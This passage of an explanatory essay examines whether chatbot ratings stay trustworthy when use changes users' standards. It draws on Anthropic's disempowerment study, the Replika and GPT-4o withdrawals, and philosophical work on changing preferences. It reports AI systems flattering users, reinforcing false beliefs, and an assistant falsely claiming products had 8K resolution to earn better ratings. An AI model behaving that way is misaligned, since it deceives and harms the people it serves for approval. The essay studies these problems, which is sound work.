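For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-ups than this baseline. The researchers found consistent patterns across subject areas, so the difference isn't simply due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

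Among conversations with signs of actual distortion, those in which a user had adopted a false belief still had more thumbs-ups than the baseline. Those with distorted value judgments or actions had substantially fewer.

This split could arise even if no user's standards have changed. Someone whom Claude has convinced that her colleagues are plotting against her rates the conversation highly because she thinks she has learned something important. Someone who sent an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote, and then felt that "it wasn't me", gives a low rating because he has seen the result and still wants his messages to sound like him. His rating suggests that users can correct a chatbot when they can see its mistakes, but a person with a false belief may never notice anything to correct.

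The figure for value judgments deserves little weight. The researchers found no actual cases of this kind in the December sample, and while developing the classifier they could not find any positive examples to check it against. The rated conversations it flagged could be false alarms.

### How much of the approval is built in

Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs of distorted actions often include regret, which helps to explain the low ratings. For adopted beliefs, the ratings are probably skewed upwards instead, because the classifier identified these beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write this are presumably more likely than most to press the thumbs-up.

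A similar problem affects users' ratings of conversations with only the potential for distortion. The classifier is instructed to treat a user's objections as a reason to rate potential distortion of beliefs as less severe. Suppose Claude tells two people that their neighbours are spying on them through the television. One believes it and gives a thumbs-up, while the other keeps objecting and gives a thumbs-down. The classifier is more likely to count the first conversation as severe, even if Claude's replies were equally bad in both. Sharma and colleagues argue that if users noticed and disliked this kind of reply, their ratings should reflect it. But some of the users who disliked it would have objected, and their conversations may then have dropped out of the category.

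Timing could also account for part of the difference. The share of thumbs-ups rose from about 74% in the last three months of 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. Because the comparison pools all the months, these conversations would have a higher share of thumbs-ups than average even if users did not prefer them. This effect is probably small. If such conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would raise their share of thumbs-ups by about 0.9 percentage points.

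The people who press these buttons are also unusual in that they chose to give feedback, perhaps because a conversation was especially helpful or especially bad. The classifiers assessed everything up to the rated message, so a user could have approved of one useful answer in a long, otherwise worrying exchange.

Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply, and they might have liked it just as much. The randomised experiments on flattering advice did make this comparison, and participants rated flattery above criticism. The Claude data suggest that something similar may happen when people bring their own problems to a commercial product, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the ratings.

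### A test of the preference model

If users approve of distorting conversations, a model trained on human preferences might favour the replies that cause them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers needed prompts that were likely to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 invented conversations, each ending with a message such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered each one ten times, under instructions to validate users and tell them what to do. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most reliably produced disempowering replies.

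For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 labelled each reply as disempowering or not. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a preference model scores N replies and the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model scores highly, so this is an easy way to see where training on its scores might lead.

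They compared the preference model with two artificial selectors, one that always chose a disempowering reply if there was one and another that always avoided them. Suppose that 30% of the possible replies to a prompt are disempowering. With eight replies to choose from, the first selector will find a disempowering one about 94% of the time:

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

The second selector will almost always find an alternative. A selector that ignores whether a reply is disempowering will pick a disempowering one 30% of the time, however many replies it has to choose from.

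Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent selector. The share of disempowering replies stayed close to its starting level as N rose to 32.

This is evidence that training on people's approval does not always make a chatbot more harmful. If it did, stronger selection should have produced more disempowering replies. Users' thumbs-ups seem to favour such conversations, but this preference model did not strongly favour them, perhaps because its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. The effect of approval therefore depends greatly on how a company uses it and what it combines it with. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 fits this view, since the company believes that the thumbs signal did harm by weakening another signal that had been restraining flattery.

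The result is only partly reassuring, because the preference model did not reduce disempowering replies either. Training with it would do little to stop a chatbot that already gives them. The model may also have favoured such replies on some prompts and disfavoured them on others, with the effects cancelling out in the average. And the test did not include a preference model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which might have favoured or disfavoured these replies much more strongly.

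The paper includes four pairs of replies in which the preference model scored the disempowering one higher. In one pair, a user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat and then return to the report. The reply labelled disempowering gives orders and a 45-minute timetable, and it scored 0.838. The other adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds doable, and it scored −0.139. Under the usual formula for preference models, about 73% of people would prefer the orders.

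Many readers would probably agree with them, since the user is tired and hungry and has asked for a decision about lunch. If many of the replies labelled disempowering are like this one, a preference model that treats them neutrally isn't making much of a mistake. The labels were also unreliable, and Sharma and colleagues found replies that received different labels for no apparent reason.

### Whether people want to defer

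Sharma and colleagues also suggest that their results may reflect a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as bad in itself. Children rightly rely on their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else take charge. Someone who has thought about it and still prefers to have Claude write their difficult emails can sincerely approve of the result, and it would be presumptuous to count their thumbs-up as an error.

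Some users, however, wanted to defer but wished they didn't want to. In one group of conversations in the paper, people described Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, and about half of them called this a problem but continued anyway. Others repeatedly asked for reassurance, sometimes after promising to stop, and said they couldn't help it. These people resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A thumbs-up from one of them might express the craving, but they can't use the button to express their wish to be rid of it.

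Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined in newer models, but that reducing it further will not be enough because users actively seek such help. Many of these conversations, it says, depend on users handing over their judgment as well as on Claude accepting it.

### What single conversations leave out

The classifiers examined each conversation separately and did not track users over time, so the study cannot show whether long use of Claude changes what people approve of.

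The paper's definition of disempowerment also doesn't clearly cover changes to a person's values. It counts a value judgment as distorted if it departs from the person's own values. If months of conversation had changed those values, the person's new judgments would match the new values. The paper mentions that one could also study damage to a person's ability to sense what matters to them, but it focuses on the resulting judgments.

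One group summary comes close to describing a change in users' standards. According to the summary, when Claude told people how they should spend money, date or improve themselves, they often adopted its prescriptions as their own standards. But these were standards for how to live, not for judging a chatbot's replies. The summary may also be inaccurate, because a language model wrote it, and Sharma and colleagues observed during development that such summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

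The rated conversations cover more than a year, and the potential for distortion became more common over that time, particularly after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. It also occurred within the riskiest subject areas, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude or asking it for advice. That would mean that using Claude had changed its users. But different people may have started to leave ratings, or better models may have given users fewer plain failures to complain about, so that the remaining problems made up a larger share of the sample.

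The paper also compares each subject's monthly popularity with how often conversations about it had potential for distortion. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software. The first figure does not show that people are drawn to such conversations, because any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months tend to be strongly correlated. Sharma and colleagues add that a positive correlation could appear in the subjects where users dislike disempowering replies least, even if users dislike them in every subject.

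Tracking change requires measuring the same people more than once, as Ibrahim and colleagues did over three weeks and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* did over four weeks. Anthropic could learn more from its own data by comparing individual users' ratings over time, or by asking people a few months later what they think of a conversation they had approved of.

### Later work

The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper by Sharma and colleagues in 2026, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. Anthropic's models judged conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, and the company could choose what to publish. But the main finding is not good publicity for Anthropic, and the researchers released their classification instructions so that other companies could apply them to their own products. Rates for other chatbots may differ a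 lot, since they behave differently and attract different users.

*Who's in Charge?* has influenced research on teaching people to use AI. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), for example, compares a set of learning objectives with the three kinds of distortion, but it does not test whether users approve of them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines severe cases more closely, following long exchanges in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. As in the Claude study, the labels came from a language model, which agreed only moderately with the majority of human readers. Because of false positives, the paper recommends using these labels only for broad statistics or to select conversations for people to read. The same caution seems sensible for the Claude study, whose categories are just as subjective.

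Anthropic's later study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Users' disapproval can thus make a chatbot more sycophantic within a single conversation, before anyone has trained it on their ratings.

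To reduce this sycophancy, Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships and had Claude write two replies to each. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave, so users' approval played no direct part in the grading. Anthropic then tested its models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In the conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement. It also acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude.

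## Users who asked for the old model back: Replika and GPT-4o

Companies usually change a chatbot's model without asking its long-term users, so those users rarely get to judge the replacement. Twice, though, many users disliked a change enough to ask for the old version back. Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, restricted its chatbot in February 2023, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Both changes were partly meant to make the product safer.

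### Replika in 2023

Replika users create a companion that can act as a friend, mentor or partner. Luka, the app's maker, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some experienced it as a romantic rejection, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*. Italy later fined Luka €5 million.

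In late March 2023, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that people who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the January version. Later customers, who had not got used to the old version, did not get this option. This limit makes sense as compensation for customers who had lost something they had paid for, but it would also make sense if only those customers had come to need the old version.

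The regulator was concerned about children, so adults who protested the change to Replika were not necessarily rejecting the reason for it. The GPT-4o correction was meant for the same people who objected to it.

### How GPT-4o left and came back

GPT-4o appeared in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and OpenAI said it had also reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

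Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying users soon got the old model back. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

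The restoration was incomplete. In late September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had presented this as a safety measure, but people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could lose it just when they wanted it. Some started a petition against the switching.

### The second removal

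On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users preferred its style and warmth, and needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model. It said that newer models had improved in these areas, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

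*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a petition that disputed what the 0.1% figure meant. The petitioners wrote that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to select it by hand, and that free users could not select it at all. The objection is fair, because a low share of all users is weak evidence about the preferences of people who had no choice. Even 0.1% of several hundred million users would be several hundred thousand people.

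OpenAI also faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental-health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its retirement announcement.

The model did not disappear all at once, because developers could still use it in their own software. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI's documentation for developers, Wu and 量子位:

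| Date | What users or developers lost |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| 17 February 2026 | The developers' version that tracked the one in ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o in custom chatbots made by business and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 | The original version from May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | The versions from August and November 2024 |

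GPT-5.1, one of the two newer models that OpenAI said users' feedback had shaped, itself left ChatGPT on 11 March.

About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February and brought hundreds of paper cranes. By October, the main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures. Campaigners had also begun to ask for less. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others could run it, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to 量子位.

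### What people wrote about the loss

Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined both changes in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Harvard Gazette reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT.

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

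The study's main limitation is that people chose whether to post. Those who post on Reddit are more likely than most users to use the apps heavily, and some may have had few friends offline to begin with. De Freitas suspects that both the users' circumstances and the design of the apps contributed. He predicts that average users would react in the same way but less strongly, though the posts can't be used to test this prediction.

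The share of negative posts can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if angry people post more often or contented ones stop posting. The researchers measured people's language, not their clinical condition. Paying ChatGPT users could choose GPT-4o again for several weeks of the month after the change, so some of the negative posts may have been about other faults in GPT-5.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied what the protesters said they had lost. Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories. All 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who disliked GPT-4o had little reason to use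 the hashtag.

Emotional uses also seem to have been overrepresented among complaints on Reddit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (30.5%) in the week after GPT-5's release involved emotional engagement. An earlier study had put such uses at 1.8% of all ChatGPT use. People who confided in ChatGPT may have lost more than others, or they may have been more willing to complain in public.

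### The case for believing the users

Someone who has used a chatbot for a year knows things about it that a tester cannot learn in an afternoon. When users complained about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, OpenAI came to agree. The people who complained in August may have been different, but it would be inconsistent to trust complaints of too much warmth and dismiss complaints of too little.

A newer model can be better on average and still be a poor substitute for a particular person. Many of the August complaints were specific. One person in Lai's sample had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative, or unreliable for complex professional work. OpenAI partly accepted these complaints when it said that users needed time to transfer their work. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026,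 found that people also argued about whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

Some of these needs existed before GPT-4o. 量子位 cites a Forbes report that autistic people had used the model to sort out their feelings and put them into words. If someone who has struggled with this all their life wants to keep the model, that is good evidence that it helps them.

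Other complaints were about how OpenAI had behaved, and whether these are justified does not depend on whether GPT-4o was good for anyone. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. A user can be right that a company should give notice before withdrawing a product, even if that user's fondness for it is unhealthy.

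Even users whom GPT-4o had changed may have been right about it, since people also change for the better.

### The case for discounting their verdict

Even if all these users were sincere, it is unclear what their protest shows, because using the chatbots may have shaped what they wanted. Nobody needed GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, but by August 2025 some people said they could not do without it. In the meantime, they had been talking to a model that OpenAI trained partly on users' choices between replies, which made it good at pleasing people like them.

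Kirk and colleagues found that after only four weeks with a warm chatbot, users were increasingly sad to part with it, and their wellbeing had not improved. Many GPT-4o users had talked to the model for a year or more, about whatever mattered most to them. They might protest against losing it whether or not it had done them good, just as Frankfurt's willing addict would protest against losing the drug.

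Some posts suggest that the users' standards had changed as well. One person, whose companion was called Rui, wrote of the replacement, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai observes that such users saw the companion as inseparable from the model it ran on. If users judge a chatbot by whether it is that particular companion, every successor will fail, however good its advice. Nobody could have held that standard before using GPT-4o. The standard isn't irrational, since people feel the same way about friends, but a company cannot use it to find out which model gives better answers.

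The July coalition wanted the GPT-4o of March 2025, and Altman had called the late-March version too flattering. The coalition argued that publishing the weights would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. None of those categories covers emotional reliance, which OpenAI said it was trying to reduce.

This argument is weakest when applied to people who missed GPT-4o for their work. It is also weaker than it may seem for the others, because a product can help create a need that isn't bad, as a piano often does for people who learn to play it.

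### Whether these bonds are attachment

Researchers describe the grief as a sign of attachment, but they disagree about whether the word fits. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person turns to in distress (a safe haven) and whose support gives them the confidence to explore the world (a secure base). People seek to be near such a figure and are distressed by separation. The review *Human-AI attachment* describes scholars who object that other studies use "attachment" too loosely and who want chatbot research to keep strictly to this definition.

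De Freitas argues that attachment theory does fit AI companions. According to the HBS AI Institute, he thinks they engage the psychological systems through which people receive and give care. The protest posts partly support this claim, since they describe comfort in bad times and distress at separation. They contain less evidence that GPT-4o or Replika acted as a secure base. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that an app that makes people feel guilty for leaving undermines the reason attachment is beneficial.

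*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. These events were associated with separation distress, depressive symptoms and grief that people often described in terms of death. The review's conclusions about cause are preliminary. According to the review, existing evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

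Strong attachment to a chatbot may also be distinct from difficulty coping with its loss. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for cases where a person cannot adapt to losing a particular AI relationship and suffers lasting distress or disruption to daily life. It presents this as a hypothesis to test. By this definition, someone who was deeply attached to GPT-4o, grieved for a while and then adapted would not have AI attachment dysregulation.

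Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that people's reactions to losing a companion chatbot depend partly on how human they think it is, whether they see the loss as final and whom they hold responsible. Two people with equally strong bonds might therefore react differently to the same update. Lange, in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that AI companionship cannot meet the conditions that the norms of personal relationships assume, because a third party, the company, controls what the companion is.

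Even if these bonds are attachment in the strict sense, that would not be enough reason to trust the protesters' judgment. Children become attached to neglectful parents as well as caring ones, so distress at separation is poor evidence of good care. Evidence that a chatbot served as a secure base would count more in its favour, because it would mean that the bond helped people with the rest of their lives.

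### Evidence that could decide between the two readings

The most useful evidence would be a record of what people wanted before they adopted the chatbot. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that came close. Researchers compared nearly 2,000 active Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned using it with their posts from the year after, and also compared them with the posts of similar people. Replika users came to write more about their relationships, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

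That study measured distress, but its design could also help trace what people want from a friend or an adviser. If Replika's users had wanted an endlessly patient listener before they started using it, their protest in 2023 would look more like testimony. Finding that the wish appeared only after months of use would support the second reading.

Researchers could also ask people who never used GPT-4o to compare its replies with those of its successors, without telling them which model wrote which. If these newcomers liked GPT-4o's replies as much as its loyal users did, the preference could be explained without supposing that using GPT-4o had created it. If they liked the replies less, using GPT-4o might have created the preference, or people who already loved warm replies might have been the ones who stayed with it.

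Outsiders can try this test only until January 2027, when developers lose access to the remaining versions of GPT-4o. Those versions date from 2024. The later version that ChatGPT's users knew is already unavailable to outsiders, so only OpenAI could run the test properly.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with its successors to test the claim that the newer models were colder, and found that their empathy had not changed. Such a comparison can show whether users described the new model accurately, but not how they came to prefer the old one. It may also miss the jokes, habits and turns of phrase that made GPT-4o feel familiar.

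Finally, researchers could ask people for their views months after the loss. Some users were still campaigning in October 2026, but those who had moved on had no reason to post. If most former users no longer missed GPT-4o, the craving might have faded, or newer models might have reshaped their tastes. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could follow people who stopped using chatbots altogether. Some might say they are glad to be free of the habit, as many former smokers do, while others might still miss the model and be able to say what it had helped them do.

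## Ways to judge a chatbot when its users have been changed by it

Neither OpenAI nor the people who wanted GPT-4o back could show whose opinion of the model deserved more trust. Philosophers and economists have long argued about similar cases, in which a choice or policy changes the values by which people later judge it. Most of their examples concern careers, parenthood or public policy, but their work suggests several alternatives to simply accepting users' current ratings.

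### Taking users at their word

One argument for trusting users' current ratings is that users know what they wanted from a conversation and have to live with the result. Some policymakers apply a similar criterion to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any options. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, examines the idea that a nudge should improve people's lives in their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, link this idea to the liberal political tradition because it gives authority to the people who make the choice.

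The criterion is easiest to apply when people already know what they want and the nudge only helps them get it. According to Sunstein, it becomes ambiguous when people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or when a nudge produces the preferences by which they judge it. A chatbot that changes its users' standards creates the same ambiguity.

The classic example of an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what seems possible, comes from the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. He thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Yet if welfare means getting what one wants, he loses nothing by going without them. The preface to the 2016 edition considers people whose preferences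 adapt without limit. Anything would satisfy them, so no one could use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

Something like this may have happened on a small scale in the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, where ratings of the cold versions rose slightly. Some users may have decided they didn't care for warmth because their chatbot offered none. A company that relied on such ratings would get credit for whatever its chatbot happened to supply. A chatbot can also persuade users not to want what it doesn't offer, whereas the fox had to persuade himself not to want the grapes.

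Current ratings are still useful for catching failures that users would object to even if their tastes had changed, such as a recipe that leaves out the flour. They are least reliable for qualities that users might come to want through long use, including warmth, agreement and reassurance.

### Asking the person they used to be

A company could ask people what they want from an adviser before they start using its chatbot, and judge later conversations by those answers, which using the chatbot cannot have influenced.

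This works well for temptation. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone who, at one o'clock, wants to spend five minutes on social media. Five minutes later they want to stay for half an hour, but by 1.31 they once again think five minutes would have been best. They could install an app beforehand that ends the visit on time. Their wishes before and after the visit agree, so it seems reasonable to follow those rather than the wish in between. Similarly, a user could ask a chatbot in advance to stop giving reassurance after the second request.

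However, a person's new idea of what makes a good adviser may never change back, and then their later wishes will not support the original ones. Pettigrew doubts that the "dead hand of the past" should have so much control over a person's decisions. Enforcing old wishes can also be criticized as paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A company that imposes a time limit because of a questionnaire from two years ago is overruling an adult who has changed their mind, whereas someone who installs a time limit is restricting themselves.

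The earlier self can also be the worse judge. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. The book would meet her current literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. A chatbot that taught people to write well could likewise raise their standards, and its ratings would then fall because its teaching had made them harder to please, even with its own prose.

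Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and expects that spending time with a less serious friend would help. Judged only by Giang's current tastes, that friend's influence would count as damage. This suggests that a company would do better to ask new users how they would like to change, as well as what they like now. Someone who says they want to get better at taking criticism has approved in advance of a chatbot that gradually makes them less fond of praise.

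People can only give this approval for changes they foresee. A person who starts using a chatbot for recipes may not expect to be confiding in it a year later. Pettigrew also discusses what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change a person's core values. Someone without children may prefer to be a person who puts friends first. After adopting a child, they may value time with the child more and also be glad to have become someone who does. Their second-order preferences have changed along with their first-order ones, so asking about them raises the same problem again.

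Pettigrew's own solution is for people to decide by taking a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a user would have given a blunt chatbot 70 and a flattering one 40 at the start. After a year with the flattering one, the user gives the blunt one 50 and the flattering one 80. If both selves count equally, each chatbot averages 60, so even a small change in the weights determines which scores higher. And as long as the later self has any weight, the company can raise the flattering chatbot's average by making that self like it more. Pettigrew offers the rule to people deciding about their own lives, and it is less attractive for a company that can alter one of the selves being averaged.

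### Asking people who have used something else

People who have never used a particular chatbot can judge its replies without its influence, especially if they don't know which chatbot wrote them. But they can't tell how they would feel about the replies after long use, such as when a joke appears for the twentieth time. In the month-long trial, the warm versions' lead in ratings shrank with use.

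A crossed design would combine experienced users with people whom the chatbot has not affected. In the following invented example, a company assigns people at random to use chatbot A or chatbot B for a month. Everyone then rates both, out of 100:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who used A | 72 | 58 |
| People who used B | 55 | 66 |
| Average of the two groups | 63.5 | 62 |

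In an ordinary A/B test, people rate only the version they used, so the company would see 72 for A and 66 for B, a lead of 6 points. When both groups rate both chatbots, A's average lead is 1.5 points.

The other 4.5 points come from the effect of the month on people's ratings. A's users rate A 17 points higher than B's users do, while B's users rate B only 8 points higher than A's users do. Averaging the groups takes away half of each advantage, so A loses 8.5 points and B loses 4. In general:

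lead in an ordinary test = average lead + ½ × (A's advantage with its own users − B's advantage with its own users)

Here that is 1.5 + ½ × (17 − 8) = 6. Because the company assigned people at random, the differences between the groups should come from the chatbots they used, apart from chance. An ordinary test with the same people would count this effect as part of A's lead, without showing it separately.

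The table doesn't show which group changed. A's users may have grown fond of A, or B's users may have come to like A less. Ratings from a third group that had used neither chatbot would help. If that group gave A 56 and B 64, A's users would have changed the most, and the newcomers would prefer B by 8 points. Averaging the first two groups' ratings doesn't give a neutral verdict, because it mixes the opinions of people whom A has influenced with those of people whom B has influenced.

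During the final ratings, neither chatbot should have access to earlier conversations, because A's own users may otherwise rate it highly for having adapted to them. The company should also hide the chatbots' names to reduce the effect of loyalty, and have everyone rate the same replies, about strangers' problems rather than their own. Even then, some of the difference in ratings could reflect familiarity with A's style rather than a new standard of judgment.

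Most importantly, a crossed design measures influence without showing whose judgment is better. Suppose A flatters its users, who have come to expect agreement and now find B's candid replies cold. Or suppose A is a demanding tutor whose users have learned to spot weak arguments, while B's users find A rude and pedantic. Both cases could produce the same ratings. To tell them apart, the company would need other evidence. It could, for example, plant mistakes in some replies and check which group catches more. That would test users' judgment of facts and reasoning, but not their views on how kind an adviser should be.

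Existing studies have used parts of this design. In one experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to flattering, neutral or challenging chatbots for three weeks, and in another they let newcomers compare all three. A crossed test would end the three-week experiment by having its participants make the same comparison. The A/B tests that Meta and Chai have described measure how each group behaved with its own version, so they cannot separate a version's quality from its effect on the group's standards.

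### Waiting until the results are in

People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings depend on how people expect the advice to turn out, and that a chatbot can raise its score by making them too optimistic. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which whoever judges the chatbot first sees a likely outcome of following its advice.

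For their main test with real people, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played the customers and judged the service. It judged one version immediately after the conversation, and the other only after learning from a simulation whether the product met the customer's needs.

The simulation can help even if it isn't accurate, because it uses the facts about the product and the customer's decision and leaves out the assistant's sales pitch. An assistant that exaggerates can still persuade the customer to buy, but the exaggeration can't make the simulated purchase turn out well.

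The researchers then gave 200 people shopping tasks with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could find out about the products only by asking one of the assistants. They rated it once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. In the last row of the table, a purchase that fails the requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, with more points for a lower price:

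| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings barely indicated which assistant was better. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate judgments claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while one trained on hindsight admitted that none of the three on offer had it. Training on hindsight also helped slightly outside shopping. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate judgments and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

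These results make a good case for delaying ratings when users will eventually learn the facts. The couple whom the simulated booking assistant congratulated on a table it hadn't reserved would find out before rating it. But Liang and colleagues told participants what to require, and their mathematical model treats preferences as fixed. A more persuasive assistant might have convinced a buyer that nobody needs 8K. That buyer would take home a television without it, learn that it wasn't 8K, and still give a high rating.

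Similarly, the man who argued with his sister might realize in hindsight that he was wrong about her but still think that a good adviser takes his side.

People may also be glad about a decision because the decision itself changed what they value. Pettigrew's 2018 book gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby and is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, but she will have a different child. Once she has a child, she will love that child more than any she might have had instead, so she can expect to be glad if she doesn't wait. Few people would call that a good reason not to wait. Similarly, a user may be delighted with a chatbot because it changed their values, but their delight doesn't prove that the change was right.

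Carroll and colleagues attribute the appeal of hindsight to the belief that people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined over time. That is plausible if people learn from many sources, but less so if the chatbot they are judging has been one of their main sources. A company could ask former users for their opinion after some months without the chatbot, which would give short-lived influence time to fade, as most of the effect did in the political persuasion trials. But former users are an unusual group, since many left because they were dissatisfied.

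Liang and colleagues' experiment suggests that OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction will help most if users have seen how the advice turned out, such as whether the code ran or the apology worked. If they haven't, waiting longer to ask them may just make a mistaken impression firmer.

### Asking how the change came about

Another approach is to examine how a person came to hold a new standard, without deciding which of their selves is right. Christman (1991) argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* that a person's desires are their own only if those desires developed in the right way. He wanted to improve on accounts based on how well a person's desires fit together in the present. A brainwashed person's desires might fit together perfectly, and Christman notes that someone could manipulate an entire life "coherently".

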